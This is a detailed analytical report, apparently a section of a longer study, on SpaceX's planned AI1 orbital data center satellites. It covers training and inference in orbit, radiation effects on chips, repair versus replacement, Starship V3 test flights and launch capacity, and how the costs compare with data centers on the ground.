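The batch size of one million tokens makes training in orbit look slower than it has to be. Each of the 8,000 racks would get only 125 tokens, so it would do very little work between exchanges. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with batches of up to 16 million tokens. At that size, the slowdown would be about 25 times in the cube and 110 times in the flat grid.

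Faster laser links would help even more. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) calculate that links between closely spaced satellites could reach about 10 terabits per second. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so a receiver ten times closer collects a hundred times as much light. In the lab, the team has sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction over a short path. With 10-terabit links and batches of 16 million tokens, bandwidth would no longer limit training in van Berkel's cube.

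A message would also take 600 microseconds to cross the cube, compared with 4 on the ground, and the usual methods of averaging send the data across the middle several times. Operators would have to keep 8,000 satellites in formation and up to 48,000 laser beams on target, while Google has only simulated a formation of 81. Larger satellites wouldn't help the network, because if each one did the work of eight, the cube would shrink to 10 satellites along each edge and only a quarter as many links would cross the middle.

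Van Berkel concludes that training the largest models in space at a competitive cost is not credible within two or three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic. This seems right for AI1, whose lasers would carry about a terabit per second in total. But the obstacle is engineering, and later satellites flying in tight formation with much faster links could do much better.

### Inference on one satellite

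Inference avoids most of this traffic because copies of a trained model don't have to synchronize with each other. Van Berkel considers inference in space promising if the whole model fits on one satellite. Only requests and answers then have to travel to and from the satellite, which should work about as fast as a ground rack with the same chips.

SpaceX seems to have reached the same conclusion. It describes AI1 as a satellite with "localized compute" that sends its results to Starlink, and Notebookcheck reports that the satellites are meant for inference. Musk has also talked about linking the racks on different satellites by laser, but SpaceX is building its large training cluster on the ground.

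Small models already run in orbit. *SpaceMoE* (2026), a paper on running language models across satellites, reports that the Chinese company Guoxing Aerospace first tested one there in September 2024. Starcloud's satellite has reportedly run Google's Gemma.

AI1 could run much larger models. If it has the 21 terabytes of GPU memory in a standard rack, it could hold at most roughly 10 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 40 trillion at half a byte each, with no memory left for requests.

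Each request also needs memory for the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for all the text it has read so far. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026), a November study that assumes one Vera Rubin rack per satellite, gives the cache size for a 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. A request of 32,000 tokens, about the length of a short book, takes 12.6 gigabytes. If a trillion-parameter model took up one terabyte and needed the same cache per token, an AI1 could hold about 1,500 such requests at once, or about 50 requests of a million tokens each. Chatbots, document summaries and most coding work would therefore fit on one satellite.

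### When a model needs several satellites

A model too large for one satellite could run on two, with the first half of its layers on one and the rest on the other. Each token would require one round trip between the satellites, which would take light less than a millisecond at a distance of 100 kilometers.

Operators on the ground also split up models that would fit in one rack, because different stages of the work suit different hardware. Reading a request keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy, while writing the answer depends mostly on how fast the chips can fetch data from memory. One group of machines can read the request and then send the KV cache to another group, which writes the answer.

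Troch and colleagues find that this could work even between satellites 1,000 kilometers apart, because the distance adds only about 3 milliseconds. The speed of the link matters much more. Sending the cache for a 32,000-token request takes about a second at 100 gigabits per second and an eighth of a second at 800. For the requests they studied, the transfer makes up 24 to 31 percent of the wait for the first token at 100 gigabits per second and 4 to 6 percent at 800.

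Another method, putting a model's "experts" on separate machines, works only at short range. Experts are blocks of parameters, and many large models use just a few of them for each token. Separating the experts can make more efficient use of the chips, but the machines then have to exchange data at every layer for every token. The Qwen3 model has 94 such layers, so at a distance of 100 kilometers, light's travel time alone would add 63 milliseconds per token and limit each user to about 16 tokens a second.

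At 100 tokens a second, each token takes 10 milliseconds. To keep data exchanges between satellites to a tenth of that time, the satellites would have to fly within 1 to 3 kilometers of each other, even with 800-gigabit links. SpaceX's first sample layout put them about 4 kilometers apart, where signal travel time would total 2.5 milliseconds per token, a quarter of the available time. AI1 could therefore run very large models across several satellites, but probably not with all the efficiency techniques that operators use on the ground.

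### How long users would wait

SpaceX calls the sun-synchronous orbit "low-latency." Troch and colleagues calculate a round trip of about 5 milliseconds for a user directly below the satellites' path, and about 80 milliseconds for one 10,000 kilometers away, if the request goes through relay satellites like Starlink's. If the distant user's request went by fiber to a ground station near the path instead, the round trip would take about 150 milliseconds. These figures cover only signal travel time.

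At 80 milliseconds per round trip, an AI agent that called programs on the ground 200 times during a task, one after another, would spend 16 seconds waiting for signals. That is a small part of an hour-long task but a large part of a one-minute task. Running the programs on the satellite avoids the wait only if the data they need is there too.

### What radiation does to the chips

Above the atmosphere, cosmic rays and protons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field strike a satellite's chips. The damage builds up over years, and engineers measure the total radiation dose in rads. A single particle can also flip a bit, which changes a stored number or spoils a calculation but usually doesn't damage the chip.

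Van Berkel reports that Starlink satellites use some radiation-hardened chips. But these chips cost more than ordinary ones and are several generations behind, so they aren't an option for AI. An orbital data center has to use ordinary chips and cope with the errors radiation causes.

Google has published the best test of how ordinary AI chips would withstand radiation in orbit. At a cyclotron in Davis, California, the Suncatcher team exposed one of Google's Trillium TPUs to a proton beam while the chip ran memory tests and a language model. They also tested the server that controls it. They estimate that a chip shielded by the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum would receive about 150 rads a year in a dawn–dusk orbit, or 750 rads in five years.

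| What happened | Dose in the test | Equivalent in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory began to show irregularities | 2,000 rads | After 13 years |
| No permanent failure from the total dose | Up to 15,000 rads | 100 years |
| Wrong result with no warning | One per 17 rads | 9 per chip each year |
| Memory error the chip couldn't correct | One per 44 rads | 3 or 4 per chip each year |
| Chip crashed | One per 5,000 rads | Once in 33 years |
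| Server crashed because of its CPU | One per 450 rads | Once in 3 years |
| Server crashed because of its memory | One per 400 rads | Once in 2.7 years |

The total radiation dose should not wear the chips out within five years. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that, at one inference per second, radiation would spoil only about one inference in three million.

However, each AI1 satellite has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. If they were as sensitive as Google's hardware, a satellite would have nearly two silent errors a day, about five uncorrectable memory errors a week and a server crash every two weeks. During inference, these errors would usually cause an occasional wrong answer or a restart. A training run across 8,000 satellites would have a silent error about every six seconds, and the averaging step could spread it to every copy of the model. Google leaves the effect on training for further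 study.

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends several layers of protection. Error-correcting memory can repair most flipped bits, and software can save its progress regularly and check its outputs. The satellite can also run critical calculations more than once. Repeating every calculation would cut its output by at least half, so this makes sense only for a small part of the work.

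### What Google's test leaves open for Nvidia

Nvidia's hardware for the first Starmind satellites is a modified Vera Rubin system, which Google did not test. Chips have historically become less sensitive to radiation as their features shrank, but Google notes that this trend does not continue beyond the 5-nanometer generation. Rubin is a 3-nanometer chip, so it could be more sensitive to radiation than the TPU.

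Google also used only protons. Cosmic rays include heavier particles, which are much rarer but can cause a short circuit that destroys a chip. The beam was 8 centimeters wide, enough to cover the processor and its memory but not a whole rack's switches and power converters. The test delivered years' worth of radiation in minutes or hours, so it couldn't show the combined effect of radiation and years of heat.

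The shielding Google assumed would also add weight. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter. If Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy computer takes up about half a cubic meter, enclosing it would take roughly 100 kilograms of aluminum. The computer's case and nearby parts of the satellite would provide some of that shielding, but the weight estimates for AI1 leave little room for the rest.

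Starcloud's H100 shows that an Nvidia chip can work in orbit, but one chip is too few to estimate a failure rate. SpaceX and Nvidia could answer most of these questions on the ground by exposing complete, running computers to beams of protons and heavier particles. Neither had published results from such a test for Vera Rubin by early December.

### A station designed for repair

Turyshev's *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) is the most detailed study of upkeep. It describes a hypothetical one-megawatt station with ten working spacecraft of 100 kilowatts each, one spare, and 200 compute cartridges that onboard robots can replace. The table shows some of the failure rates Turyshev assumes.

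| Part | Number | Yearly failure rate | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cartridge, 5 kilowatts | 200 | 12% | 24 |
| Storage module | 700 | 3% | 21 |
| Transceiver | 400 | 2.5% | 10 |
| Network switch | 40 | 8% | 3.2 |
| Coolant pump | 40 | 4% | 1.6 |
| Radiator panel | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| All parts, including others | | | 70 |

The robots would also replace 323 to 349 parts a year on a schedule, including each compute cartridge every four years. In total, they would make about 400 replacements a year, or more than one a day. The station would stock 21 spare cartridges to last the six months between deliveries. Twelve of these cover the expected failures, and the other nine are there in case more cartridges fail than expected.

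Turyshev wants no more than one replacement in a thousand to need outside help. Robots on the International Space Station have changed batteries and cameras under remote control, but nobody has shown that robots can do hundreds of replacements a year at close to that reliability.

His failure rates are also assumptions, and he says the one for cartridges could be wrong by a factor of two to four. Data from the ground allow a rough check of these rates. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. That is about 9 percent per chip per year, the same as Forethought's assumption for all failures in orbit. The rate of permanent failure was presumably lower, because some chips work again after a restart.

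A 5-kilowatt cartridge would hold about two Rubin GPUs at AI1's average power, so Turyshev's 12 percent works out to roughly 6 percent per GPU. He is therefore assuming that chips in orbit would fail about as often as chips on the ground, despite the radiation and the shaking of launch. This may be true, but it isn't a cautious assumption.

### Repair or replace

AI1 resembles one of Turyshev's spacecraft without the robots, warehouse or replaceable cartridges. His failure rates are still useful for AI1, but his figures for spare parts and robot labor don't apply. If AI1 lost 12 percent of its remaining computing power each year, it would have about 53 percent left after five years, compared with 62 percent under Forethought's assumption.

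SpaceX could put spare chips on each satellite and switch them on as others fail. Google calls this kind of redundancy the simplest solution. At a loss of 9 percent a year, a satellite would need about 115 GPUs at launch to have 72 still working after five years. The spares would add a lot of cost and weight but sit idle at first, so letting the satellite's output decline probably makes more sense.

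SpaceX plans to let worn-out satellites burn up in the atmosphere and launch replacements. Turyshev considers this acceptable for early demonstrations but not for anything beyond a few megawatts. Replacing his 5-ton spacecraft every four years would require launching 12.5 tons a year per megawatt, compared with 1.25 tons if only the cartridges were replaced.

However, this comparison depends on how heavy the satellites are. Turyshev's spacecraft weigh 50 tons per megawatt. If AI1 weighs 3.6 tons and averages 160 kilowatts, it weighs 22.5 tons per megawatt, and replacing it every five years would take 4.5 tons per megawatt a year. Allowing for chips that fail before replacement raises this to about 6 tons a year per working megawatt. Turyshev's repairable station would need 5.3 to 9 tons a year for all its parts and supplies, and would initially weigh more than twice as much.

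So if SpaceX can build AI1 that light, throwing satellites away would take no more launch capacity than repairing them. Turyshev rules out disposal at scale only if spacecraft don't become much lighter for their power. He also expects operators to replace their chips every three to five years to keep up with newer ones, so a repair late in a satellite's life wouldn't be worth much.

Disposal works less well when a cheap part disables an expensive satellite. Suppose AI1 has two coolant pumps and can run on one. At Turyshev's rate of 4 percent a year, about 3 percent of satellites would lose both pumps within five years, or around 200 in a one-gigawatt fleet. Their computers might still be in good condition. A third pump would prevent about four-fifths of these losses, unless the pumps shared a design fault.

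If cooling failed, automatic circuits on the satellite would also have to cut the computer's power within a few seconds. By Turyshev's formula, a half-ton computer drawing 160 kilowatts would warm by about 0.6 °C a second without coolant and use up a 25-degree margin in 40 seconds.

Turyshev wants no more than 1 to 3 percent of whole spacecraft to fail each year. For a gigawatt of AI1 satellites, that would be about 60 to 190 losses a year. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 satellite-years without a loss. SpaceX could collect that much data in one year with 300 satellites, which a company with a handful of prototypes could not do. But at the production rate Musk wants to reach by the end of 2027, Gigasat would build more than 4,000 satellites during that year of testing, before SpaceX knew whether the first 300 had lasted.

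## May to November 2026: Starship V3, the rocket AI1 depends on

No rocket in regular service could launch AI1 in the numbers SpaceX wants. Falcon 9, the rocket SpaceX now uses most, flew about 165 times in 2025, its busiest full year, and carried an average of about 13.4 tons per flight. At that average, launching a gigawatt of AI1 satellites would take nearly 1,070 flights, or more than six years at the 2025 pace, even if the satellites weigh no more than the 14,300 tons that SpaceX's figures imply.

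Falcon 9 could still launch the first few satellites. If each AI1 weighs between 2.1 and 3.6 tons, an average load would be three to six satellites, provided they fit inside the rocket's 5-meter-wide nose cone when folded. But Falcon 9 lands only its first stage, so SpaceX would have to build a new second stage for every few satellites.

SpaceX designed both stages of Starship to be reusable. The first stage is Super Heavy, a booster with 33 methane-burning Raptor engines. The upper stage, also called Starship or the ship, has six more. Two mechanical arms on the launch tower are supposed to catch each stage when it returns, so that it can fly again without being brought back by sea. If SpaceX lost both stages on every flight, launching a gigawatt of AI1 satellites at 100 tons per flight would use up 143 boosters, 143 ships and almost 5,600 engines.

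### How many satellites fit

The ship's Pez-like dispenser releases satellites one at a time through a slot near the nose, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026). The largest load so far is 26 Starlink V3 satellites. At van Berkel's figure of 2 tons each, that is about 52 tons, or roughly half of the 100 tons SpaceX designed Starship V3 to carry.

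SpaceX hasn't shown how it would fold and stack AI1. If the folded solar panels averaged a centimeter thick, each satellite's 600 square meters would take up 6 cubic meters. The panels of fifty satellites would then fill about 5 meters of the length of a 9-meter-wide rocket. The radiators and computers would need more room, but weight looks like a tighter limit than space. The dispenser may be a bigger problem, because SpaceX built it for flat Starlinks, and AI1 has a half-ton computer in the middle.

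Basenor reported a figure of 30 to 50 AI1 satellites per launch, but it is secondhand. The blog post *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026) attributes it to SpaceX by way of another website. With a 100-ton payload, the figure implies that each satellite weighs 2 to 3.3 tons.

The payload may also be smaller in AI1's planned orbit. Companies usually quote payloads for eastward launches, which gain speed from the Earth's rotation. A sun-synchronous orbit runs slightly against the rotation, so the rocket has to supply about half a kilometer per second more. For a ship that weighs 150 tons empty, this would cut a 100-ton payload by roughly a third.

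### Two suborbital flights

SpaceX first flew V3 on 22 May, on the program's twelfth test flight. The ship deliberately stayed just short of orbit. It lost one of its three vacuum engines, which have large nozzles for use in space, but ran its other five engines longer to compensate. It then released 22 dummy satellites, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026).

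The booster did worse than the ship. As the ship's engines started, they pushed the booster into a turn about 90 degrees from the intended direction, and some of the booster's own engines also had problems. SpaceX lost it before it reached its landing point in the Gulf, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, required an investigation before Starship could fly again, as Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reports. The FAA closed its review on 13 July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026).

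Flight 12 therefore showed that the new dispenser worked, but not that V3 could reach orbit or recover a booster.

During Flight 13's ascent on 24 July, all six of the ship's engines worked. The ship released 20 real Starlink V3 satellites, which were due to open their solar arrays and connect to the Starlink network by laser before burning up. This was the closest test yet of what AI1 must do after release, though AI1 has larger panels and must also unfold its radiators.

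The ship also restarted an engine in space and came down gently enough in the Indian Ocean to stay intact. The booster hit the water hard, with only about five of the 13 engines it needed for landing still running.

### Orbit in September, a catch in November

Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September, on Flight 14. The ship lost a vacuum engine again, and SpaceX's launch commentator told viewers it would not go to orbit. About ten minutes later, controllers decided the remaining engines were healthy enough. A 19-second burn put the ship into orbit about 275 kilometers up, according to Foust (2026) in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*. Over the next half hour, the ship released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, and SpaceX made contact with all of them.

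SpaceX had planned about six orbits but brought the ship down after fewer than two because of the lost engine. According to SpaceX's summary, reproduced in *SpaceX Report* (David, 2026), two of the booster's 33 engines failed to restart for the trip back, and two of 13 for the landing burn. The booster still made a controlled splashdown.

V3 had now delivered working satellites, which is the minimum AI1 needs. Losing an engine would matter more on an AI1 launch than it did on this flight, because a ship with a full 100-ton load would have less propellant to spare. AI1 would also have to use its own thrusters to climb from 275 kilometers to at least 600. With ion thrusters like Starlink's, the climb would take little propellant but probably several weeks, during which the satellite would earn no revenue.

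Flight 15 launched on 13 November with another 26 Starlink satellites. After 14 orbits and 22.5 hours, the ship returned to Texas, where the tower's arms caught it, according to Cosmic Log's *SpaceX catches a Starship from orbit for the first time* (2026). CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket* (2026) also reports that this was the first recovery of a Starship from orbit. It was a big step for AI1 because SpaceX never recovered the equivalent part of Falcon 9, its upper stage.

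SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster. But its engines stopped too early on the way back, and it diverted to the Gulf, according to *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (Greenwood, 2026). Cosmic Log mentions a fuel-system alarm whose cause SpaceX was still investigating. *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX has caught three boosters, on Flights 5, 7 and 8. All three were older versions, so SpaceX has yet to recover a V3 booster.

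No ship has flown twice either. Greenwood points out that SpaceX first has to check the heat shield, engines and other systems. SpaceX reflew two older boosters in 2025, but only after several months each. Foust reports that Musk expected to refly both stages at the end of 2026 or, more likely, early in 2027, with rapid reuse later that year. In August, Musk planned to catch a ship by the end of the month, so the catch came about two and a half months late. That is a small delay for a new rocket, but rapid reuse is harder than a single catch.

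There were no reports of a sixteenth flight by early December.

### Launches per gigawatt

One gigawatt would take 6,667 satellites at the June peak power figure, or 133 to 222 launches at 30 to 50 satellites per launch. The table is based on weight instead. The first column uses SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton. The second uses the heavier July satellite at its average power, or about 22,300 tons per gigawatt.

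| Load per flight | Launches for 14,300 tons | Launches for 22,300 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tons, as designed | 143 | 223 |
| 67 tons, after a one-third cut for the orbit | 213 | 333 |
| 52 tons, the most so far | 275 | 429 |

The first V3 flights were 46 to 66 days apart, or about six a year. Even the lowest number in the table is more than twenty times that rate. SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell said in June that the company was aiming for one launch a month.

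Falcon 9 is the best precedent for how quickly a launch rate can grow. It flew six times in 2014 and took 11 years to reach 165 flights a year. Musk's target of a gigawatt a year by the end of 2027 would require Starship to achieve most of that increase in about a year, if he meant launched satellites and not just finished ones. Starship's launch rate should grow faster than Falcon 9's did, because SpaceX has more money and experience than it had in 2014 and can fill every flight with its own satellites. But a twentyfold increase in a year seems very unlikely when SpaceX has not yet reused a Starship upper stage.

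Failures would also hold it back. If 2 percent of flights failed, 143 launches a year would include about three failures, and each could destroy around two days of Gigasat's output at its target rate. The pause for an investigation might delay deployment more than the loss of the satellites. The FAA's review ended 52 days after Flight 12. At 143 launches a year, SpaceX would make about 20 launches in that time.

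### Every hour

Kennedy reports that Musk has talked about launching a Starship every hour within four to five years, or by around 2030 or 2031. That would be 8,760 launches a year, carrying 876,000 tons. This capacity could put up 61 gigawatts of AI1 satellites a year at 70 kilowatts per ton, or 88 gigawatts at the 100 kilowatts per ton in SpaceX's long-term plan.

Even hourly launches would fall short of the 10,000 a year that SpaceX's goal of 100 gigawatts a year requires. At AI1's stated ratio, the goal would take 14,300 launches a year, or 39 a day. Musk wants to reach the goal by about the end of 2029, before the date he gave for hourly launches.

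The number of ships SpaceX needs depends on how soon each one can fly again. A returning ship usually has to wait about a day for the Earth's rotation to bring its landing site back under the orbit, so it can fly at most about once a day. If each ship could launch once a week, SpaceX would need three ships for 143 flights a year and 168 for hourly launches. If each could launch only once a month, it would need 12 and 730. Boosters return within minutes, so SpaceX could manage with fewer of them if it could check and refuel them quickly.

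### Pads and permits

The FAA allows 25 Starship launches a year from Starbase, SpaceX's site on the Texas coast. SpaceX wants to raise the limit to 100 and then, within several years, to 456, according to the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). In the second phase it would launch only on weekdays, averaging almost two launches a day. Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026) reports that the FAA has not yet published a draft of its environmental review and has extended the first round of public comments to 7 December.

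The notice contains a restriction that matters a lot for AI1. Rockets would leave Starbase on headings between 40 and 115 degrees, where 0 is north and 90 is east. The tilt of the resulting orbit follows from the heading and the latitude of the launch site:

cos(tilt) = cos(latitude) × sin(heading)

At Starbase's latitude of 26 degrees, these headings lead directly to orbits tilted between about 26 and 55 degrees. That range includes the 30-degree orbits SpaceX wants for half of its constellation, but AI1's sun-synchronous orbit is tilted about 98 degrees. Turning that far during the climb would greatly reduce the rocket's payload, so SpaceX would probably have to launch AI1 from somewhere else. The notice's landing directions seem to suit ships returning from near-polar orbits, so a ship launched elsewhere could still land in Texas.

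Florida is the most likely near-term alternative. Falcon 9 has reached polar orbits from there by flying south along the coast, though Starship would need its own approval for that route. *Proposal* (Bower, 2026) reports that SpaceX has applied for up to 76 Starship launches a year from Complex 37 at Cape Canaveral and is preparing another pad at NASA's neighboring Kennedy Space Center.

The 456 launches a year from Starbase and 76 from Complex 37 could deliver about 3.7 gigawatts of satellites a year if every flight carried 100 tons of AI1s and could reach the right orbit. Musk's goal of 10 gigawatts a year by the end of 2028 would take more than 1,400 launches a year.

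To add launch capacity, SpaceX plans to build a new spaceport on the Louisiana coast, which it announced in August. *SpaceX to expand beyond Texas Starbase with new Louisiana spaceport* (Cameron, 2026) puts the investment at $100 billion or more. The site would have ten launch and landing complexes, with construction starting in 2027, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Unveils 10-Pad Spaceport In Louisiana For Starship* (2026). *SpaceX to build world's largest spaceport in Louisiana* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the site could eventually handle over 10,000 launches a year. At that rate, each complex would launch a rocket about every nine hours.

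But the first flight from Louisiana is not due until 2029, according to Space Daily's *Louisiana built stages of the Saturn V rockets* (2026). SpaceX's own construction plans therefore make it close to impossible to reach 10 gigawatts a year by the end of 2028, even if the satellites and chips are ready.

The US government is trying to speed up launch approvals. In July the FAA proposed easing environmental reviews of launches, according to *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches* (Pawlyk, 2026). An executive order in August set a goal of more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030 across all companies. SpaceX's long-term plan would need ten times as many launches for AI satellites alone. *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too* (Johnson, 2026), an opinion piece that opposes the FAA's proposal, reports that the agency's projections range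 from 500 to 10,000 launches a year.

### Starlink and the Moon

AI1 will have to compete for Starship flights with SpaceX's existing work. In August the company stopped launching Starlinks on Falcon 9 from Florida as it moved to Starship, Foust reports. If SpaceX built V3 Starlinks as fast as its Redmond factory was building Starlinks in early 2026, and launched 26 at a time, they would need 140 Starship flights a year, almost as many as a gigawatt of AI1 satellites would need. Full 100-ton loads would cut the Starlink flights to about 73.

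NASA is also waiting for Starship, which it plans to use to land astronauts on the Moon from 2028. The lander has to refuel in Earth orbit, and Spaceflight Now reports that each landing could take up to about 15 tanker flights. SpaceX must first land once without a crew, so the two missions together could use more than 30 launches. The tankers have to launch within days of the lander, so they could occupy the pads completely during those weeks. SpaceX hasn't yet shown that it can transfer fuel between ships in orbit, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, called the technology for handling the fuel a top risk.

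None of this should stop SpaceX from launching a first AI1 in 2027, since a few satellites could share a flight with Starlinks if they can use the same orbit. Musk's promise of "significant scale in 2028" is more at risk. Even if SpaceX filled all 25 Starship flights that Starbase's current limit allows that year with AI1s, it could launch only about 675 satellites at 3.6 tons each. Together they would average 108 megawatts of computing.

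## What computing in orbit costs compared with computing on the ground

At current prices, published estimates put the cost of computing in orbit at one and a half to almost four times the cost on the ground. Cheap Starship flights would close most of the gap, but to close all of it SpaceX would also have to build its satellites very cheaply. The chips cost about the same in both places, so computing in orbit would be cheaper only if a satellite and its launch cost less than a building and its electricity.

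### A gigawatt on the ground

In his July study, van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $35–60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run. The research group Epoch AI puts the typical construction cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion if the gigawatt also has to cover cooling and other overheads. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* describes a cost breakdown by the research firm Bernstein, whose percentages imply a total slightly above $30 billion. Van Berkel's range looks reasonable, though the newer figures are in its lower half or just below it.

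His split between computing hardware and everything else is less convincing. He puts the hardware at $12–20 billion and power equipment, cooling, land, construction and utilities at roughly $27–41 billion, while Epoch has $30 billion for hardware and $14 billion for the rest. Rack prices support Epoch's estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives just over $5.6 billion for nearly 2,200 Nvidia racks, or about $2.5 million each. At that price, the 8,333 racks in a gigawatt would cost $21 billion, not counting the networking between them.

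A satellite replaces only a data center's building, power equipment and cooling, so the comparison depends heavily on their share of the total cost. Computing in orbit could save $14 billion of construction by Epoch's figures and up to $41 billion by van Berkel's.

A building also lasts much longer than a chip, so purchase prices alone make computing on the ground look more expensive than it is. In a separate cost model, Epoch AI spreads each purchase over its working life and includes the cost of capital. The resulting annual cost is 24 percent of the purchase price for servers and 13 percent for buildings. The table applies those rates to the $44 billion site and adds van Berkel's running costs.

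| One gigawatt on the ground | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | $7.2 billion |
| Building, power equipment and cooling | $1.8 billion |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion |
| Staff, maintenance and taxes | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $9.9 billion |

Only $2.7 billion of this pays for anything other than computing hardware. Even if SpaceX could build and launch its satellites for free, computing in orbit would be only 27 percent cheaper than on the ground.

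### How little the electricity saves

"You're power constrained on Earth," Musk told an audience in March, according to Michigan Public's *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space* (2026). His argument is about the supply of power, and the price of power is a much weaker reason to go to orbit.

A rack that draws 120 kilowatts for five years uses about 5.3 million kilowatt-hours, which cost $315,000 at 6 cents each. Epoch uses an average US industrial price of 8.34 cents and adds 14 percent for cooling and other overheads, which brings the bill to about $500,000. The rack costs about $2.5 million, so free electricity for five years would save the equivalent of 13 to 20 percent of its price.

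Power in orbit costs money because someone has to build and launch the panels. Forethought estimates that this power would cost 2.5 to 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour if launches cost $50 per kilogram. Compared with paying Epoch's price, using it would save $200,000 to $310,000 per rack over five years.

Scientific American reports that Google's Suncatcher team thinks launch costs must fall below $200 per kilogram by 2035. At $200, launching a 1.7-ton AI1 would cost about $340,000, roughly as much as the electricity it would save, which helps explain the threshold. SpaceX would then have to pay for the satellite itself out of what it saved by not needing a building on the ground.

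Higher electricity prices on the ground would make orbit more competitive, but they would have to rise a lot. *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a later paper by Turyshev in which computing in orbit costs 19 to 29 percent more than on the ground, even at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. The costs become equal when electricity on the ground reaches about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. According to Tomaswick, that is more than three times what data centers pay in states like Texas, and even in California industrial users pay only about 21 cents.

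### The price of a kilogram

Estimates of today's launch price per kilogram vary widely. According to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*, SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 flight at about $74 million, which is $5,500 per kilogram at the rocket's average load in 2025. The bank BNP Paribas estimates $1,500 to $3,600, according to SatNews (2026). Forethought uses $1,500, as does *Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026), a study for Boston Consulting Group. The consulting firm Bain & Company uses only $600. Part of the difference is probably SpaceX's profit, which is included in the price customers pay but not in what a flight costs SpaceX.

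If AI1 is as light as SpaceX says, a gigawatt weighs 14,300 tons. Launching it would cost $14.3 billion at $1,000 per kilogram and $2.9 billion at $200. The heavier July design, at about 22,300 tons per gigawatt, would cost $22.3 billion and $4.5 billion. (Van Berkel gives $2 billion at $200 per kilogram because he uses Musk's original 100 kilowatts per ton.)

Starship's cost per kilogram depends mostly on how often SpaceX can reuse it. Forethought assumes that a complete rocket costs $90 million to build and that each flight costs another $2–5 million to operate. It divides the total by a payload of 150 tons, or 180 if SpaceX discards the upper stage. SpaceX designed the current version for 100 tons, and the payload may be only about 67 tons in AI1's sun-synchronous orbit. The last two columns show Forethought's costs recalculated for those smaller payloads.

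| Flights per vehicle | Cost per flight | Forethought's payload | 100 tons | 67 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster 10, ship 1 | $41 million | $228 per kg | $410 per kg | $612 per kg |
| Both 10 | $14 million | $93 per kg | $140 per kg | $209 per kg |
| Both 25 | $7.6 million | $51 per kg | $76 per kg | $113 per kg |
| Both 100 | $2.9 million | $19 per kg | $29 per kg | $43 per kg |

Ten flights per vehicle would therefore bring AI1 close to Google's threshold, but SpaceX's public target of $100 per kilogram would take more than 25. Forethought reports that one Falcon booster has flown 33 times and that about 15 flights is typical. The Starship upper stage is harder to reuse because it returns from orbit and needs a heat shield, and SpaceX has not yet flown one twice. A larger version of the rocket would lower every figure in the table, and SpaceX has talked about one that could carry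 200 tons.

### The price of the satellite

Once launches are cheap, a satellite costs more to build than to launch. Based on the table of ground costs, a ground operator spends $2.7 billion a year on everything except computing hardware. The same annual spending would pay for roughly $11.3 billion of satellites and launches, if the satellites wear out as fast as servers do.

Chip failures shrink that budget because they waste the panels and radiators that served the failed chips. Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of all hardware other than chips, because losing 9 percent of the remaining chips each year means losing 38 percent over five years. That seems too high, since most of the chips that fail work for part of the five years. On average, a satellite would have about 80 percent of its original capacity, so adding 25 percent is closer.

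This leaves about $9 billion per gigawatt, or $1.4 million for each of the 6,250 satellites of the July design. At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite would use half of that, leaving SpaceX about $720,000 to build the solar arrays, radiators, batteries, lasers, thrusters and frame. At $100 per kilogram, it could spend $1.1 million on these parts, or around $350 per kilogram of the satellite's mass excluding the computer.

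That would be very cheap for a spacecraft. Forethought puts the cost of replacing a satellite today in the low millions of dollars. But it is conceivable for a mass-produced machine made mostly of silicon and aluminum. At 20 cents per watt, a high price for ordinary cells, the solar cells for one 160-kilowatt AI1 would cost about $32,000. Most of the money would go on assembly, testing and the more complicated parts, where building thousands of identical satellites a year should lower costs most.

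Turyshev expressed the same trade-off as a formula in his spring paper. Orbit can compete only if

launch cost per kg + build cost per kg ≤ ground infrastructure cost per kW ÷ satellite mass per kW

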